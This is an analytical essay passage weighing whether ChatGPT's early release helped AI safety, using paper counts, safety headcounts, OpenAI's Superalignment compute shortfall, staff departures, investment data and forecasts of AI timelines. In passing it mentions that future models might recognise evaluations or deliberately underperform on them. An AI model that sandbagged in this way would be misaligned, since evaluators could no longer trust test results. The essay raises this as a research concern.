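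Public records of incidents have at least become more plentiful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 362 cases in 2025, compared with 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. But companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. One of the main gaps was information about the effects of models after release.

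### Why the number of papers grew

Early release could have increased the number of safety papers by supplying usage data, giving researchers models to study, or drawing attention to the subject.

Usage data explains very little of the growth in published papers, because few papers use it. It may have mattered more inside companies, where it helped shape InstructGPT and later safety tests, but paper counts can't measure research that companies keep private. If learning from users was the main benefit of early release, most of that benefit never appeared in published papers.

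Access to models is a much better explanation. In Silva and Oduro's collection, 37.6 percent of safety papers analysed a model's internal workings, which requires its weights, and 21.4 percent designed attacks, which often requires only a paid interface. Few of the people doing this work could have used a company's private models. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found at least one author from Google DeepMind on 107 of its 2,328 papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51, so at least nine in ten papers had no known author from any of these companies.

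One objection is that before ChatGPT, researchers could already download GPT-2 and use GPT-3, including improved versions, through OpenAI's API. Some safety researchers were already doing good work on these models. On this view, ChatGPT gave researchers little they needed and left them less time, because it attracted so much commercial investment.

The counts support part of this objection. Researchers could already have written many of the later papers in 2022, when the three machine learning conferences had only 48 safety papers, so lack of access can't have held all of them back. But a jailbreak is possible only if a model has been trained to refuse something, and in 2022 few such models were open to outsiders. In 2023 researchers gained public chatbots to attack and, with Llama 2, a downloadable assistant whose refusals they could study by examining its internals. Better models probably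 made some new research possible, while much of the rest had only lacked interested researchers.

Most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers outside dedicated safety groups, which attention to language models helps to explain. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Dedicated groups were therefore publishing more, but their share had fallen. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of full-time technical safety researchers only doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 300 to 600, far less than the increase in papers.

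ChatGPT is the most likely source of much of this attention, since GPT-3 had been available for more than two years without a comparable effect. Language models in general also drew attention, however, and the number of safety papers may have grown largely because so many researchers switched to studying those models. ETO's *AI safety* page, which uses a broad definition, shows that the number of papers grew by only 66 percent between 2019 and 2024 in the United States, where the leading chatbot companies are based, compared with 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India. Expanding universities and research budgets could explain part of that difference.

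If a company had given a model only to selected researchers, it would probably have left out most of the people who later wrote safety papers. Those people could get downloadable weights without being vetted, and could use them for research that ChatGPT's interface did not allow. Mass release seems to have mattered mainly because it made people want to study the models.

More papers do not necessarily mean more progress. People attracted by a popular subject may choose problems that are easy to score, and the heavy use of automated metrics is consistent with that. *Safetywashing* found that better scores on many safety tests may reflect only a more capable model. Citations are not much more reliable, because a paper can be widely cited without solving anything. ETO found that safety articles received 28 citations on average, against 16 for AI articles overall, but the safety figure partly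 reflects ETO's broad definition of safety.

The counts may also miss the most influential research. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities, even though Anthropic and OpenAI published far fewer papers. OpenAlex, the database they started from, contained no Anthropic papers, so they collected those from the company's website. Google DeepMind's published output on generative AI fell sharply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps partly because it wanted to keep results from competitors. If so, commercial competition reduced what a leading company shared in the same year that the number of safety papers at conferences more than tripled.

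## Researchers, funding and computing power

The number of safety papers can grow without many people making a career of alignment, because researchers from other fields may write one and move on. Full-time staff, money and computing power are better signs of a lasting commitment. Critics of early deployment say commercial work drew all three away from alignment, while defenders say commercial success paid for a much larger field.

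### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed public counts. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he put the field at about 400 full-time equivalents, with about 300 in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* raised the estimates to 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

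McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an "intuitive guess" at its size. He also listed when each organisation opened and when some of them closed. Adding up the technical organisations that existed at the end of each year gives a rough series.

| End of year | Technical safety staff | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 154 | |
| 2021 | 264 | +110 |
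| 2022 | 386 | +122 |
| 2023 | 522 | +136 |
| 2024 | 580 | +58 |
| 2025 | 604 | +24 |

These totals use each organisation's latest size for every year since it opened, so they overstate the early years. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers are counted from 2021, although the company must have hired many of them later. The slowdown after 2023 may not be real, since new organisations are small and easy to miss.

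The field was growing before ChatGPT. Organisations that opened between 2020 and 2022 had 247 technical staff in 2025, about the same as the 243 at organisations that opened later. Some of the older organisations may have expanded because of ChatGPT, and this comparison doesn't account for that.

A better test is to compare the 2025 count with an earlier forecast. The model in McAleese's 2022 post, written before ChatGPT came out, predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, and the later count was 25 percent higher. The difference is a rough upper estimate of what ChatGPT and everything after it added, because McAleese had also found organisations he had missed the first time. One reader pointed out that his estimate for 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 people to more than 100, which ChatGPT can't have caused. The comparison also can't measure the effect of the GPT-3 API, which was already in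 use during the last years of data behind the forecast.

Suppose ChatGPT did add 25 percent to the number of researchers, and their average productivity stayed the same. The extra researchers would make up for the lost time only if the launch shortened the time left before very capable AI by less than a fifth.

Non-technical work grew much faster, increasing fivefold between McAleese's two estimates. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300. McAleese found that growth in non-technical work sped up around 2023. If ChatGPT enlarged the safety field, it probably expanded policy work more than technical alignment research.

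All of these counts are uncertain. Several readers thought McAleese had missed many people at the large companies, where he counted only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. One reader argued, based on McAleese's past revisions, that the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher. The non-technical total may be too high, because it includes policy institutes that also work on other aspects of AI.

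### Safety's share of staff and money

McAleese estimated that technical safety staff had been growing by 21 percent a year. A reader who compared this with figures for capabilities researchers thought that group was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If it grew by 35 percent a year, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would fall by about a tenth annually.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and reportedly two or three were at xAI.

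Olson's total is more than four times the 85 technical safety researchers whom McAleese counted at the first three companies a few months earlier. She probably included people who filter harmful content or write policies. Her figure of 11,000 employees includes salespeople and office staff, so safety's share of research staff could be higher than 3.4 percent. Neither count gives a reliable ratio of alignment to capabilities researchers, and there is no matching figure from before ChatGPT to show how much the ratio has changed.

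Funding figures are even rougher. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts total safety spending, including by companies, at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, compared with more than $100 billion for capabilities. Both are secondary sources, and the estimate of the total depends heavily on what counts as safety. But even if safety spending were five times the top of that range, capabilities would receive at least 16 times as much.

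Whether the number of safety researchers or their share of the field matters more depends on the problem. If learning to detect deception takes a fixed amount of work, for instance, 600 people will finish sooner than 300, however many others are building models. But if every new generation of models brings new faults, safety researchers can fall behind even while their numbers grow.

### The Superalignment promise

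The best-documented case of alignment losing out to other work concerns computing power. In July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they set themselves four years to solve the problem and acknowledged that RLHF would not be enough for such systems.

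OpenAI planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. It therefore promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" over four years.

OpenAI's promise was vague in three ways. It covered 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller part of the total as the company bought more. OpenAI set no timetable. It also expected other teams to contribute, although it called the new team its main bet, so the team might not have been entitled to the full 20 percent.

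The timetable alone could make a large difference. An anonymous source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI could say it had kept its promise by giving the team 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled annually, the team's share would then fall from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

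About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn it never received anything close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

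Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Because the team lasted less than a year, nobody can rule out that OpenAI would have provided most of the computing power later. But a company planning to do so would have had little reason to keep refusing requests from a team that was so far below its share.

Leike gave his reasons in public, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". BTW Media also quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* summarised his complaint as too few resources for the team and too little say over the company's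 work.

A power struggle probably contributed to the shortage too. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, who returned within days. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage grew worse afterwards, when the team no longer had a leader with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said that the problems had existed from the start. The power struggle can explain why this team lost the argument over computing power, but the overall shortage presumably came from the demands of ChatGPT's users and of training new models.

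Commercial success also gave OpenAI more computing power to share. The Information reports that Microsoft has invested more than $11 billion in the company. A company that gives alignment researchers 2 percent of its 1,000 machines provides 20, twice as many as a laboratory that gives them 20 percent of its 50. Even if OpenAI broke its promise, it may have given alignment researchers more computing power than they would have had at a small research laboratory, but it published no figures that would settle this.

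### Departures and reassignments

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by August the year's departures had reduced the company's researchers on the long-term risks of AGI from about 30 to about 16. John Schulman, a co-founder who had worked on WebGPT, was among those who left. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI's risks, which would reduce what the rest of the field could learn from the researchers who stayed.

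Rosie Campbell, another former safety researcher, gave a similar account when she testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity to a profit-making business. She said OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and later became more like a product company, NeuronFeed reports. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 by 2021, so on her account a commercial service on that scale had not yet changed the culture. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports the verdict, but the jury was not deciding how much OpenAI should spend on alignment.

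The departures continued, though not everyone who left was an alignment researcher. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a critical commentary, reports that OpenAI broke up its seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The team was meant to ensure that the company's work benefited humanity, a much broader goal than technical alignment. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned the same month and wrote of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most". *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in July that one of its most senior safety and policy executives would leave.

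People who leave OpenAI may continue to work on alignment elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Chang mentions several others who made the same move. Kokotajlo said some members of the Superalignment team who stayed were doing similar work in other groups. The roughly 14 people he counted as leaving equal only about 2 percent of the technical field in 2025. But they included some of the field's most experienced researchers, and anyone who went to a university or nonprofit lost access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

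In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, written after the Superalignment team closed, Holmes considered the case for spreading safety researchers across a company, while accepting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside the people training a model can influence it directly, and their colleagues are less likely to ignore them. But they lose their own budget and a manager whose main concern is systems that don't exist yet.

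The reply to Leike from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, makes this drawback more serious. They said the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. This fits OpenAI's belief in learning from each model. It also means OpenAI could spend more on safety every year while spending less on the problem it had given the Superalignment team.

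The largest diversion from alignment research may be of people who never joined a safety team. Alignment research requires much the same skills as training a commercial model, and some of the researchers who taught GPT-3 to summarise went on to improve OpenAI's products. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, adding jobs in product development, engineering, research and sales. Epoch AI, a research group, found that growth in AI companies' job advertisements was concentrated in technical roles that help customers use AI. Some of the people in those jobs might otherwise have worked on alignment, but most would probably have gone to other technology companies. Nobody has measured how many would have done each.

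### Where new resources came from

Government institutes are the clearest new resource to appear after ChatGPT. Britain and the United States set theirs up in 2023, and the European Union's AI Office followed in 2024. These three bodies had about 135 of the people on McAleese's lists, or one in eight. Britain's institute had 50 technical staff, more than he counted at any company.

Governments probably would not have acted so quickly if few voters or ministers had used a language model. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 also contributed, as did a statement that hundreds of researchers and executives signed that May, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the signatories had been worried before 2023, but ChatGPT probably made more people willing to listen to them.

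By 2026 a warning could attract enormous attention without the release of a new product. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post that received 159 million views. A few weeks later, David Robinson, who had led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, also resigned. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson called for AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants. Defenders of early release can reply that the public cared about these warnings because it already knew the companies and used their products. If so, release helped create an audience, but this doesn't show that the audience was needed as early as 2023.

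ChatGPT contributed less to training programmes and grants. MATS, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* calls the largest source of new AI safety researchers, began in 2021. Redwood Research and Constellation, also on McAleese's list, began the same year. The field's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, had been making AI safety grants for years by then, mostly with money from one of Facebook's founders. ChatGPT very likely increased the number of applicants to these programmes, but the programmes and their main funder already existed.

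Product revenue depends on deployment much more directly. In May 2026 The Information reported that 34 leading AI start-ups had combined annualized revenue of nearly $80 billion, with OpenAI and Anthropic earning 89 percent of it. One percent of their share would be about $710 million, roughly six times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. Donors could not easily replace money on that scale, particularly for experiments that need thousands of expensive chips.

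But the same revenue pays for stronger models, and companies spend far more on those. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only by becoming a profit-making company. Investors who provide that money expect products in return. The Superalignment team needed a rich company to pay for its plan, but then lost out to the company's other priorities. Selling access to a limited number of business customers would also have brought in revenue, although probably much less than ChatGPT did.

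In late 2026 AI companies also began to place outside evaluators inside their offices. The evaluators need this access mainly because the companies' strongest models are not public, so they are there more because of dangerous internal models than because of public release. Release may have helped indirectly, since METR and Apollo Research, nonprofits that test models for dangerous behaviour, both date from 2023. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies were also planning a safety standards body without government oversight. It could fund useful research, but the companies would be setting their own standards.

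### What the newcomers work on

Of the 243 technical staff at organisations that opened from 2023 to 2025, 100 worked at Britain's institute, METR or Apollo, which all test models. Another 65 worked at organisations that specialise in interpretability. Only one person worked at a new organisation devoted to the theory of agent foundations, and one at a new organisation devoted to controlling misaligned models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, ended its technical programme in 2024 and turned to advocacy.

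Testing helps companies and governments decide whether a model is safe enough to use, and a good test can reveal danger in time to stop, but it doesn't make the model safe. Testing will also be harder if future models recognise tests or deliberately do badly on them, which is one reason interpretability matters. OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to search models' internal workings for problems, and to check its methods by deliberately training misaligned models. Many of the newcomers are therefore working on problems relevant to OpenAI's plan for superintelligence.

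OpenAI described superintelligence alignment as "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and urged successful researchers to switch to it. Some longtime alignment researchers think the main difficulties are conceptual, and that studying today's models won't solve them. In their view, the field can double in size and make hardly any progress on these difficulties. The newcomers might reply that theorists didn't solve the problem either in the many years before chatbots.

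A headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as an experienced researcher. Fellowships in AI safety were expected to train at least 2,000 people in 2026, nearly twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Organisations that want to hire them are short of senior researchers to supervise their work, and it takes years to become a senior researcher. If early release brought powerful AI closer, many of the people it attracted to alignment may not have time to gain that experience.

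## Whether release brought powerful AI closer

Guesses about how much closer ChatGPT brought very capable AI range from about a week to several years, largely because people compare the launch with different alternatives.

### How competitors reacted

Google could have launched a chatbot before OpenAI did. It announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, and in April 2022 it described PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. The public could try LaMDA only through a restricted app. Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google's managers were still telling staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

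Google soon became less cautious. *The New York Times* reported on 21 December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved several teams onto AI products. A month later the newspaper reported that Google planned more than 20 new products for 2023, wanted faster ethical reviews, and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Google announced Bard on 6 February. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind.

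Microsoft had hoped for this kind of reaction. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

ChatGPT clearly changed what Google released and when. It is harder to tell how much faster Google's models improved as a result, because LaMDA and PaLM already existed. The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind probably did more for capabilities than Bard did, since it pooled the two groups' staff and computing power. New competitors also made an agreement to slow down harder to reach. The Chinese company Baidu presented a chatbot in March 2023, and both Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI started that year.

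### Anthropic's restraint in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said in March 2023 that it tried not to speed up progress on capabilities, and that it had begun offering Claude because the gap between Claude and public systems had narrowed.

This episode supports Christiano's view that someone else would soon have launched a similar chatbot, because a second company had one ready. It also shows that a company could hold back even when being first would have been worth a great deal of money. Anthropic did so for most of a year, and stopped holding back only after a competitor had launched.

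Other companies did release chatbots in 2022. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to Americans in August, and Character.AI, a start-up founded by two engineers who had worked on LaMDA, launched a public test version in September. In November Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, three days after releasing it, because it produced convincing nonsense. None of these products alarmed Google as ChatGPT did. To have the same effect, a rival would have needed a chatbot that was both good and easy to use, and it's less certain how soon one would have appeared.

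### Investment before and after

The money moved quickly, but not all of it at once.

| Billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI (Stanford HAI) | About 3 | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| Nvidia's sales to data centres | 15.0 | 47.5 | 115.2 |
| Alphabet's capital spending | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, increased its data-centre sales by about 41 percent in the financial year ending January 2023. At that rate, sales would have reached about $21 billion the following year, but they reached about $47 billion, some $26 billion more. Most of the jump came after April 2023, when quarterly sales rose from $4.3 billion to $10.3 billion.

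Total private AI investment, however, fell in 2023 for the second year running, according to Stanford HAI. Some of the money for generative AI must have come from investors who would otherwise have backed other kinds of AI. This makes little difference to the pace of language model development, but it means the generative AI figures overstate how much new money entered the industry.

ChatGPT did not cause all of this. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, just before the jump in chip sales, and would have impressed investors on its own. Microsoft was already in advanced talks about a further investment in OpenAI in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's launch. The figures fit the idea that the launch started a boom, but they fit almost as well with the idea that GPT-4 would have started it anyway and the launch only brought it forward by a few months.

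### What experts expected

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It combines their answers to estimate the year by which there is a 50 percent chance that this will have happened.

| Survey | Responses | 50 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | About 2061 |
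| Summer 2022 | 738 | About 2060 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The forecast date for powerful AI barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one. This was probably more because forecasters learned what AI could already do than because events had made powerful AI likely to arrive sooner, so the change doesn't show that ChatGPT brought it 13 years closer. When researchers answered the 2022 survey, Google already had PaLM and OpenAI was finishing GPT-4, but many respondents had never used a model as good as either.

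The answers also depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts separately asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, which ought to be about as hard as doing every task. The answer was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey, which is still 69 years later than the 2023 answer for tasks. In each of the last two surveys, only about one in six of the people contacted took part, and the 2023 survey drew on more conferences than the 2022 survey.

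In the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted dates for general AI sharply earlier. This followed a run of strong results from Google and DeepMind. By 2025 the forecasts put general AI in the early 2030s, but by then GPT-4 and several later advances had also influenced them. The surveys therefore show that many experts now expect general AI sooner, but they don't show how much of that change ChatGPT's launch caused.

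### Ten billion dollars or a few weeks

The most detailed public argument about that drawback took place in early 2023, in the comments on Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success.

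Christiano disagreed on both points. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He thought its impact came from a gap between what people believed language models could do and what they could do, and that somebody was going to close that gap anyway, probably by the time GPT-4 came out. He said it was reasonable to see the launch as a "really destructive decision", but he wanted Habryka to ask how much investment it had brought forward, and by how long, instead of treating the whole $10 billion as new.

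The two meant different things by "investment". Habryka counted everything that start-ups, large technology companies and governments would spend on AI in 2023, which he estimated at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that yearly spending could vary by about half, and that products such as ChatGPT explained half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. His $10 billion was therefore 8 to 20 percent of the spending that depended on products.

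Christiano was willing to accept an estimate that total investment rose by 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Taking all other effects into account, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka himself estimated that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI 8 to 16 weeks closer. He expected the extra money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, and thought each dollar might count for three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition much worse. He worried more that Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing AI laboratories, would now both be racing. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after UBS analysts estimated that it had reached 100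 million monthly users in two months.

These are guesses by two well-informed people, neither of whom claimed much precision. Although the exchange was heated, the nearest ends of their ranges are only a few weeks apart. The disagreement over RLHF was wider. Contractors had preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only by imitation in 73 percent of comparisons, which suggests RLHF made a better product. Habryka also pointed to Bing's hostile chatbot, which Microsoft had reportedly trained without RLHF. Others in the discussion replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly. A free chatbot with a simple interface might still have become popular with somewhat worse answers, but nobody has tested that.

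In *What just happened?*, Ngo is sceptical of the idea that others would have done the same anyway. He points out that the likeliest alternatives to OpenAI were also run by people who said they were motivated by alignment, and who excused their own work on the same grounds. If each company goes ahead because it expects the others to, all of them can be right about their rivals and still produce a result that none of them wanted. This is a fair criticism of the companies as a group, but it doesn't make Christiano wrong about what would have happened if OpenAI alone had waited.

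### Holding ChatGPT back until GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Some people think little would have changed if it had held ChatGPT back and launched its first chatbot with GPT-4. They argue that OpenAI and Google were already well funded and would have kept training models through the winter, and that GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and earned just as much. Policymakers would also have started paying attention later, which would have offset part of any time gained.

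An opposing view is that progress compounds. Early investment attracts talent and buys chips, which produce better models, which attract more investment. On this view, launching a product three months early could bring powerful AI forward by much more than three months.

If the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, an event that suddenly moves the field three months ahead brings every later milestone forward by exactly three months, even though progress compounds. The gap in capability may still look enormous later, because progress is faster by then. To bring milestones forward by more than three months, the launch would have to permanently change something else, such as the number of competitors.

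It is also possible to save less. Suppose that a boom multiplies the pace of capabilities by *m*, and that the launch starts the boom *D* weeks early. In those weeks the field makes (*m* − 1) × *D* extra weeks of progress at the old pace. Afterwards both worlds move at the new, faster pace, so the launch brings later milestones forward by

*D* × (1 − 1/*m*).

Starting the boom 15 weeks early would save seven and a half weeks if the boom doubled the pace, and two and a half if it raised the pace by a fifth. Christiano's range of one to four weeks implies an increase of between 7 and 36 percent. For the lower end of Habryka's range, the pace would have to more than double. His upper end of 16 weeks is longer than the 15 weeks between the launch and GPT-4, so it makes sense only if GPT-4 would not have had the same effect or if the launch did lasting damage.

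### The overhang argument

Some alignment researchers had a reason to welcome faster progress in the short term, because it could reduce an overhang, which is unused potential (such as idle chips or untried methods) that could allow a sudden jump later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were discussing overhangs in 2008. Christiano compared neglected language models to "dry tinder". In a passage that *What just happened?* quotes, he expected that more investment in them now would "significantly slow down progress later". He also preferred that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a company that starts from a small budget can scale it up much faster.

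According to this argument, some easy gains remain, and early release makes companies pursue them sooner. Progress then runs into a limit that money can't quickly remove, usually the supply of chips, so powerful AI arrives at about the same time as it would have otherwise, but after a longer and more gradual approach.

An invented example shows how much depends on the third step. Suppose AI's capability starts at 30 and becomes dangerous at 100. The available chips would allow a capability of 40 today, and this ceiling rises by 10 a year. Without an early release, capability grows by 5 a year for four years, until someone launches a successful chatbot. After a launch, it grows by 30 a year until it reaches the ceiling.

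| | Reaches 50 after | Reaches 100 after | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling always rises by 10 a year: early release | 1 year | 6 years | 5 years |
| Ceiling always rises by 10 a year: no early release | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| Ceiling rises by 15 a year after a launch: early release | 8 months | 4 years | 3 years 4 months |
| Ceiling rises by 15 a year after a launch: no early release | 4 years | 5 years 8 months | 1 year 8 months |

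In the first pair of cases, AI becomes dangerous in the sixth year with or without early release, but early release gives researchers five years with fairly strong models instead of two. In the second pair, the boom pays for new chip factories and data centres, so the ceiling rises faster and AI becomes dangerous 20 months sooner with early release. Researchers still get longer with strong models, although they have less time overall.

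Whether that is a good exchange depends on when useful alignment research can begin. Some researchers think that work done before language models mostly led nowhere, because researchers then imagined AI as more like an ordinary computer program. They would see little harm in losing some of the years before strong models arrive. A theorist who thinks the hard problems are conceptual would think every lost month matters.

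### Did progress run into the limits?

Ngo objects that defenders of the overhang argument kept assuming something else would limit progress. People who wanted to speed up algorithms assumed chips would hold progress back, while others found reasons to increase investment or the supply of chips. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps" because the supposed limit is whatever safety researchers have not yet tried to speed up. He argues that it is simpler to expect that work done earlier lets people do more later.

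Money did not stay scarce. *What just happened?* reports that AI investment made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies' capital spending had overtaken global investment in oil and gas production. Companies were also spending to relieve chip shortages. With this spending, the ceiling in the invented example would not have kept rising at its old rate.

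Progress in algorithms has dominated the growth of models' capabilities in recent years, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the same disclosure. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so many of these much stronger models used less than five times as much computation.

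This weakens the overhang argument, because a shortage of chips does not hold back better methods in the same way. It also weakens the claim that the billions of dollars ChatGPT attracted paid for most of the later progress. Money pays for salaries and experiments that help researchers find better methods, but doubling the budget rarely doubles the number they find.

The last prediction is that progress should have slowed once the easy gains were gone. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures, expressed as the logarithm of the models' perplexity. This measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about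 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Kaplan notes that pretraining loss leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of their training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at what models can do and found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

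Progress sped up at least twice in the four years after ChatGPT, although the overhang argument implied that it would slow down. Someone who still believes the argument can reply that progress would have sped up even more sharply if companies had started later. Ngo complains that no evidence could refute this reply, because one can always imagine a worse history. He also notes that several prominent safety researchers now take seriously the idea that AI could soon improve itself very rapidly through better software alone. If it can, a shortage of chips would not have protected anyone. Ngo himself does not expect such rapid self-improvement.

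The timing of these two accelerations is also a problem for critics of ChatGPT. OpenAI's loss figures show no change of pace in 2023 or 2024, when the new money was arriving. The figures begin with GPT-3.5, the series behind ChatGPT, so they can't show whether progress was slower before the launch. Some of the acceleration in 2026 may be a late result of the boom, because it takes time to turn money into data centres and trained researchers, but critics who argue this have to explain a delay of three years.

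### Anthropic's six-week delay

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effect of Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model by six weeks. The group's model predicts that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay may well matter for Anthropic's position in the race but hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

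It is tempting to apply this result to 2022. Two to three days is between 5 and 7 percent of six weeks. The same percentage of the 15 weeks between ChatGPT and GPT-4 would be five to seven days, close to the bottom of Christiano's range. But the two delays worked in different ways:

- Anthropic put off training a model, while its other research continued. OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT and had to decide only whether to let people use it.
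- ChatGPT's effect came mainly through other people, such as rivals, investors and job seekers, who learned from it how popular a chatbot could be. By 2026 they all knew, and another company's late model would not make them forget.
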